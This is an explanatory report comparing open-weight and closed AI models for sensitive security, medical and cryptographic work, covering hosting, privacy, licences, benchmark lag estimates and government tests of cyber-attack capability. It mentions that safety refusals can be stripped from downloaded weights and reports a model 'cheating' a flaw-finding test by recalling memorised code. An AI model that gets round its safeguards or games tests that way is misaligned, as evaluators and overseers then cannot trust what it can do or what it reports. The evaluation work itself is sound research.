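# Open-weight and closed AI models for sensitive technical work: access, privacy, liability and capability

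## Two ways of using a model, and what makes work sensitive

Large language models are programs that produce text, computer code and other output in response to written requests, or prompts. Security teams use them to examine malicious software, cryptographers to look for weaknesses in ciphers, and hospitals and laboratories to work through data they may not publish. People who do such work can either rent access to a model from a company that runs it on its own computers, or download a published model and run it themselves. The choice affects how capable the model is, which requests get an answer, who can read their prompts, and what legal risks they take on.

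### Weights, and the word "open"

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Running a model on a prompt is called inference. The computer breaks the text into short pieces (tokens) and passes them through a long series of multiplications with the weights to predict the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this without asking the developer. Whoever runs the model can ordinarily read the prompt, because the computation works on the text itself, and most privacy questions about AI models start from this fact.

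*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the usual definitions of closed and open-weight models. A closed model has private weights, and people can use it only through interfaces that the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for models whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate or study the whole process. The OLMo models of the American institute Ai2 qualify, but Moonshot's Kimi, Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek do not. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, since NVIDIA publishes much but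 not all of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences, and found that none came with the account of training data that the definition requires. A hospital or ministry that downloads such a model has every weight but cannot find out what the developer trained it on. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that people want to know this, especially in fields such as health care and government.

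Many open-weight models also fall short of open source in their licences. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them freely, but several of the strongest models come with conditions written by their developers. For example, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". Such terms apply without a signature. Under the licence of NVIDIA (2026), for instance, anyone who uses the model accepts the contract. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these contracts, so it is uncertain how well they would hold up.

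### One prompt, four routes

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital finds an unfamiliar program on a server. The engineer gives a model part of the program's code and some lines from the server's log, a few of which contain patients' names, and asks what the program does and how it got in.

**A closed model from its developer.** The engineer might send the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is available in ChatGPT Work and Codex and through an API (an interface that other programs can call), according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Encryption protects the text on its way, but OpenAI's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it, so OpenAI can read the code and the patients' names. How long it may keep them depends on the contract. OpenAI can also refuse the request. A filter may flag the malicious code before the model processes it, the model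 may decline because OpenAI trained it to, and OpenAI can close the account if it draws enough flags. As AISI points out, filters, monitoring and bans all depend on the developer's control over access. That control also lets OpenAI change the model overnight or retire it. American courts and agencies have authority over OpenAI and any data it has stored, while the hospital must still follow its own country's privacy law.

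**A closed model through a cloud company.** The hospital may already rent servers from a cloud company and prefer to use the closed model there. Cloud companies can offer closed models only by agreement with the developers. In August 2025, for example, GeekWire reported that Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's API on its Azure cloud. With this route, prompts go to the cloud company's machines. Whether the developer can also see them depends on the contract, and the terms can differ between models. Using a cloud company does not get the engineer around a refusal, because the developer's training is in the weights wherever they run. The developer's rules of use normally still apply, and the cloud company can add its own filters and suspend accounts. Either company can stop offering the model. The hospital may gain some choice over where the processing happens, since cloud companies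 often let customers pick a region, but an American cloud company remains subject to American courts even when its servers are in Frankfurt.

For an engineer, using an **open-weight model on a third party's servers** is much like renting a closed model. Privacy is also much the same, because the host receives the whole prompt. The model's developer receives nothing unless it is also the host. The host decides which filters to add and which accounts to close, and it can replace the model with another version or stop offering it.

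The big difference is that the customer can switch to another host. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers, and within three days it stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights ten days after the unveiling, and that same day Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts. Most of them charged the same price as Moonshot. Moonshot cannot recall copies of the weights, but its licence requires the larger hosts to get its agreement.

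Changing the host can also change which country's law applies. Prompts to Kimi go to a Chinese company on Moonshot's own service, but to an American company when an American host runs the same weights. It can be harder to tell where a prompt is processed. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and also hosts it on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) found that customers in Bedrock's European regions can use Ergo only through global routing, which may send a request to data centres anywhere in the world. Amazon states that Bedrock does not store the data or train on them, but it offers no way to have Ergo requests processed only inside the EU.

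When an engineer runs **an open-weight model on their own machines**, the prompt stays there unless they have connected the model to a web search or another tool that sends text out. No outside company can read the prompt, filter it or close an account over it. AISI lists two benefits: no data go back to the model's provider, and the provider cannot change or withdraw the model. The model keeps any refusals that the developer trained into the weights, though according to AISI, someone who has the weights can often undo them easily. A developer can also leave a skill out of the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3's successor. An engineer who runs that model may get a poor answer about the strange program where a closed service would have refused.

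Self-hosting requires data-centre hardware for the largest models, and it makes the hospital solely responsible for meeting its legal duties. The hospital must comply with its own country's law and with the model's licence. Ergo's licence lists forbidden uses. European licensees contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, but KIberblick found no clause on which country's law governs the contract or which courts would hear a dispute. Amazon says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing among job applicants. A company that builds such a system on Ergo bears the risk alone.

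"Open-weight" describes what a developer has published, so a user who wants privacy has to check separately where the model runs. A model's status can also change. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company put the model on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Until the weights were available, anyone who used this "open-weight" model was sending prompts to Moonshot.

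### What can go wrong

Technical work can be sensitive for several reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they do not all favour the same arrangement.

Sometimes a legitimate request looks like misuse. A researcher who has found a flaw in a web browser may ask for a small program that triggers it, to convince the browser's maker that the flaw is real, but an attacker could make the same request. OpenAI tightened its safeguards on security topics when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and said these may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

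In other cases the request is harmless but the data are confidential. A clinic in Frankfurt might want a model to sort patients' letters by urgency. No filter would block that request, but if the clinic has to keep the letters inside the EU, it cannot send them to Ergo on Bedrock.

Other activity is legally risky whatever tool the person uses. Someone who gets around the software lock on a medical device to look for flaws, without the manufacturer's permission, may face claims under computer-crime or copyright law. The choice of model can also breach a licence. Within a day of Ergo's release, KIberblick found copies on the download site Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had removed. A researcher who uses one of these copies to avoid refusals violates Amazon's licence, even if the research is lawful.

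Finally, work can be sensitive because its results could harm other people, even if the request is innocent and the data public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had made the discoveries with unreleased models. The two companies are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

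The hospital engineer's prompt is sensitive for both of the first two reasons, and running a model in-house helps with both. It does little for the person with the medical device, whose legal exposure comes from the act itself. When the results are dangerous, a closed model has some advantage, at least for everyone other than the user. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their models after a discovery like the one in cryptography, whereas AISI stresses that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses that option on release. Researchers have already used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, according to a report of 29 October 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

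### The leading models in December 2026

On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest publicly available model on 3 December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, about three months behind the closed frontier, and Ergo led the American open-weight models, about six months behind. The table adds other prominent models and, for most of them, follows the division into open and closed weights that Amazon (2026) made when it launched Ergo. It replaces OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra, which Amazon included, with the GPT-6.2 models released in November. Gemini 4 Argon comes from the leading models that *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compared in October. Amazon's comparison left out DeepSeek, so DeepSeek V4-Pro comes from the open-weight models that AISI tested.

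| Model | Weights | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Anthropic | United States |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | OpenAI | United States |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Google | United States |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Moonshot AI | China |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Zhipu | China |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | DeepSeek | China |
| Ergo | Open | Amazon | United States |
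| Muse Spark Open | Open | Meta | United States |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | Mistral AI | France |

The closed models in the table are all American, and the best open-weight model is Chinese. An organisation that wants to run its own model but may not use a Chinese one therefore gives up roughly another three months of progress, by Raschka's measure. The American and Chinese governments also largely decide which models the rest of the world can use.

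### Four questions for the user

Someone with sensitive work first has to find out how much less capable an open-weight model would be than a closed one. Benchmarks and controlled tests are the most direct evidence, although a test task with a known answer may not closely resemble a real break-in. Prices and usage data are also relevant, because a model is not much of an alternative if the organisation cannot afford to run it.

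Access concerns whether a company will refuse legitimate work and whether a government might take away a hosted or downloadable model. The evidence consists of case reports and government records. Case reports are good evidence that a block happened but poor evidence of how often blocks happen, since people whose requests went through seldom write about it.

Privacy depends on who can read a prompt, who may keep it and for how long. Contracts and published policies show what companies have committed to do, which may differ from what they do.

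The remaining issue is liability, which is whether the user could lose a legal protection, break a contract or commit an offence. The authorities here are statutes and court rulings. Many of the statutes predate language models, so assessing liability partly means judging how a court would apply them.

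## Benchmark comparisons of open-weight and closed models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers can give the same tasks to every model, so benchmarks are the most common evidence on how much capability a user gives up by choosing an open-weight model. The scores are hard to interpret, though. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337 on 3 December 2026. A hospital engineer could not tell from those scores whether Kimi could handle the strange program on the server. Analysts therefore often convert the difference into time by finding how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's current score.

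### Calculating the lag

On the day of its release, an open-weight model's capability lag is

lag = D − T

where D is the date its weights became public and T is the earliest date on which a publicly available closed model had the same score or a higher one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, wrote the measure in this form, and Raschka followed the same rule.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo's weights came out 175 days later, on 1 December.

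By 3 December the two lags had grown to 93 and 177 days, although neither model had changed. Replacing D with a later date gives the lag on that date. T stays fixed until a better open-weight model appears, so the lag grows by a day every day and then drops suddenly at that release. A model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it is released. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, the lag would have passed six months by 3 November, and K3.1 Pro would have cut it to 64 days overnight. An organisation that keeps the same model for a year falls a further year behind.

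The lag measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, so nobody can yet say how long they will take to match Fable 5.2. A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in scores. In mid-June, yaroslavvb found the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4 at 51 points on another index, but Claude Fable 5 had come out eight days earlier and scored 60. Conversely, a small percentage gap can make the lag seem shorter than it is. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%, but its September edition put the lag at 4.4 months.

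### Comparing models from different years

T is often months or years in the past, so the calculation needs scores that stay comparable over time. Single benchmarks rarely stay useful that long, because models soon get nearly everything right. For this reason, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, keeps replacing the tests in its main Intelligence Index. Raschka instead used the firm's Progress Index, which relies on item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

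Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the results together. In a common version, a model of ability θ has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) on a benchmark of difficulty b, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. An analyst can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out such a method, and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that only the differences between models' scores on this index are meaningful.

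### Why the estimates range from three months to ten

Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts treat ties. Every score has a margin of error, so analysts must decide whether an open-weight model that scores slightly lower has caught up. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI counted statistical ties as catching up. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, matched GPT-4, which scored 126. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch gave it as three months in its headline.

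Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the exercise for Epoch with data from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every score, and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. This gave an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Requiring a strictly higher score would have increased the lag to six months.

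The rule for ties moves the result by two months, which is more than the difference between Epoch AI's two estimates. It has such a large effect because the scores have wide margins of error. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 with an interval from 148 to 159, which contains the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The comparison within each resample is more precise than this interval suggests, since some errors affect all models alike. Even so, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew.

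The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, half-jokingly extrapolated the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index to zero on that date. On the day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin also repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, which had hardly changed over the period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post from June 2026, plotted the lag on Epoch's index, and its curve also differed from the steep recent fall on Artificial Analysis's index.

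Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They divided the history of language models into three eras with different benchmarks, timed how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era, and concluded that the time halves with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months in the era of models that reason at length before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1, and 4.8 months in the current era of models that carry out long tasks with tools, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5. However, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it, so the time did not halve when measured from GPT-5.2. An era's first model is also an easy target, because closed developers have usually released a better one by the time an open-weight model matches it.

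Another problem is that developers may train on a benchmark's public questions by accident, or deliberately train on close imitations. One analysis from spring 2026 compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each one. This gave about 110 usable crossings. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

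Edwards and Emberson also note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Two testing problems would also make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. To protect private questions, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that promise not to store prompts, and a host's faulty set-up can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Some of the private benchmarks are also only partly private, and the known exposures favoured closed models.

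Developers can train for a benchmark even when its tasks are secret. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, draws many of its tasks from a collection with published descriptions. A developer can commission similar training tasks without seeing the originals. Still, a user's confidential files resemble a private benchmark more than a public one, because no developer has trained on them. A lag of eight to ten months is therefore a better first guess for such work than four to six, although that estimate predates Kimi K3.

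### Distillation and unreleased models

Leaked benchmark questions can make open-weight models' lag behind closed models look shorter than it is. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain why the lag has long stayed within a few months. A developer cannot collect a closed model's answers until the model is on sale. The developer then has to train on them, test the result and publish the weights, and by that time a newer closed model is often out.

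In February, Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, estimated the lag at about six months and thought it most likely to stay between six and nine. Lambert attributed much of the pattern to constant distillation from the strongest closed models. The US government has since accused several Chinese companies of this practice. But Lambert also expected distillation to matter less as developers turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Cloutier and colleagues describe a broader cycle in which one closed developer makes an advance, and others work out what it did and reproduce it, partly through distillation. These are informed judgements, and it is unclear how much of the catching up comes from distillation. If much of it does, closed developers could lengthen the lag by making their models' outputs harder to collect.

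All these estimates compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. Raschka and Epoch AI both caution that companies often have stronger models they have not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days between Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Claude Fable 5, assuming that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. The lag behind public models is still the right figure for someone choosing a tool, since customers can't use unreleased models, but it understates the lead that the closed developers' own researchers have.

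### From months to task length

METR's results offer a way to turn a lag into something closer to a difference in ability. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers estimate how long skilled people need for each of over a hundred software tasks. They then fit a curve to each model's results, with its chance of success falling as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. If the frontier's horizon doubles at a steady rate, the horizon of the closed leader exceeds that of the open-weight model by a factor of

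ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla fitted METR's data in September 2026 and found that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4.4 months. The closed models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag meant their horizon was 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. METR's own estimate from November, reported by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, was a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months, which raises the factor to 2.3 for the same lag. If a closed model had a ten-hour horizon, the open-weight model's would be 5.7 hours at the slower rate and 4.3 hours at the faster one. Even if the lag in months stays constant, the relative gap in task length widens when closed models improve faster.

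| Estimate | Lag | Ratio at 5.5-month doubling | Ratio at 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 months | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| METR data, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, June 2026 (Dborin) | just under 5 months | 1.9 | 2.6 |
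| Ergo, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Private benchmarks, spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months | 2.7 to 3.5 | 4.7 to 6.9 |

These ratios are rough because most of the lags come from general indexes, while the doubling times come from software tasks. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on its index corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the 8-point gap of early 2026 implies a factor of about 3, well above the 1.7 to 2.2 implied by a four-month lag. The stricter rule for ties, which gives a six-month lag, would raise that range to 2.1 to 3.2.

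Mozilla also found that the time horizons of open-weight models were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. There is little reason to count on this, because METR found that frontier horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, faster than Mozilla's rate for open-weight models, and the last open-weight model listed in METR's update log up to May 2026 was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025.

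The ratio between an open-weight and a closed model's time horizons is probably more reliable than either horizon in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect open-weight and closed models alike, so it would largely cancel out of the ratio.

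Absolute task lengths are also hard to interpret because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of someone new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with the lengths OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

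### What an index leaves out

An index averages scores on tasks that its users did not choose. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of the firm's main index combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to office-type knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The tests are mainly in English, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would sort patients' letters in German for a clinic in Frankfurt. Only 5% of the index depends directly on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could admit that it does not know, which might matter most to someone investigating a break-in.

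Lambert objects to averages because they can hide a large difference on a single test. Mozilla's September report gives examples, mostly from tests that the developers ran themselves. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a benchmark of command-line work, while OpenAI's Sol model of the time scored 88.8. In professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. The gap was much wider on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An engineer might not notice any difference between an open-weight and a closed model when working on a short piece of code, but probably would when giving the model a month of server logs. Security tasks need their own tests, and AISI has measured the lag on them separately.

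A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR examined GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a respectable average may therefore always fail, or always succeed, at the one task that a laboratory repeats every week. If an open-weight model always succeeds at that task, its lag behind closed models hardly matters. Lambert observes that many organisations set up an open-weight model once, if it performs well enough, and never replace it.

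Index scores are also a poor guide to refusals. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that a closed model may lose points when its provider blocks a question, but describes the effect as immaterial. That holds for the questions in the index, but a prompt full of malicious code is much more likely to trigger a filter. Fable 5 and Sol can also pass a flagged request to a less capable model, and Mozilla notes that their index scores already include such fallbacks. A user whose requests trigger fallbacks more often than the test questions do would get weaker results than expected from the score.

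The most informative comparison usually tests models on the user's own past cases with known answers, which no developer has trained on. Testing a closed model this way means sending those cases to someone else's computers. A hospital, for example, would have to remove patients' names from its old logs before using them to compare the models. METR has the same concern about its private tasks, and tests open-weight models only through hosts that do not retain data.

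## Institute tests on security tasks

General indexes are a poor guide to security work because they barely test it. Almost none of the benchmarks behind Epoch's general index cover security, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Government institutes and a few private firms have run their own tests, mostly of offensive skills such as finding flaws in software, writing programs that use those flaws (exploits) and moving through a simulated network. Defenders need many of the same skills. For example, the hospital engineer with the strange program needs reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code), which AISI included in the study it published in July 2026.

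### Short tasks and a long one

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web security and cryptography. It graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suited a technical person who knew little about security, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI averaged its success rate.

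GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February. This four-month lag held at all four levels, although eight tasks is a small sample for judging expert work. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models matched the same closed ones. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

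The long test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been among the strongest closed models for security. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

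V4-Pro was extremely cheap, however. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. A laboratory could run V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Repeated runs are useful if a computer can check the answers, but much less so if a person has to read them all. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so its real costs may have differed.

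### Why the lag was longer on the long test

Small differences in reliability add up when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a closed model completes any given step 98% of the time and an open-weight model 95%, a difference a tester would barely notice on a single step. Over 32 steps without retries, the closed model would finish 52% of its runs and the open-weight model 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true effect is smaller. A long run also requires a model to keep track of what it found millions of tokens earlier, and V4-Pro did badly on the long-text test that Mozilla reported.

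The results do not quite fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like a single obstacle than a gradual build-up of errors. AISI cautions that it cannot tell from the runs alone whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skill for a step or because it could not sustain a long plan. The difference matters to users because an engineer can help a model past one difficult step but would have to constantly supervise a model that loses track of its plan.

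AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence, mainly because it has few simulated networks. In May 2026 it had only two, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Results on its other networks were broadly consistent with those on The Last Ones, but a single hard step can hold down a model's average on any of them. The gap between four months and seven is also smaller than it seems, because it depends on whether GLM-5.2 resembled Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, or its successor, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

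The networks are also easier to attack than real ones, since they have no active defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

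The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones, between AISI's two figures. Lyptus applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 offensive security tasks, with ten professionals for comparison. The closed models' horizon had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the lag amounts to one doubling. When the best closed models had even odds of completing a three-hour task, an open-weight model would have had even odds on a task of about an hour and a half. Raising the token budget from two million to ten million made a bigger difference, increasing GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Someone with a cheap open-weight model might make up part of the lag by letting it work for longer, although GLM-5.2 stalled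 on AISI's network with a budget of 100 million tokens.

### Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot unveiled it and before the weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* uses The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. A model receives a flawed version of the software and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

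| | ExploitBench score | Tasks with full control of the target (of 41) | Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Leading US closed models, average | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network in one run out of ten. The best closed models completed it in six or seven, but the institutes did not express the gap in months. They concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of K3's overall security ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

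K3 trailed much further on security tasks than on general benchmarks, where it lagged by only 95 days. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of such work. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 was trained on, and the next strong open-weight model apparently improved by a different method.

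### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice tasks. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than twice what the institutes had measured for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17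 September.

Z.ai's most striking result needs more caution, because the model may have seen the flaws, or the repaired code, during training. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security firm Irregular investigated the role of memory by planting flaws in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory does not necessarily favour open-weight models, but it cannot help any model with a hospital's private software.

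Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 long attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, though it still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That hints at a lag of roughly eight months on long attacks, consistent with AISI's finding that the lag is longer for such attacks, but completing three scenarios at least once supports only a rough estimate.

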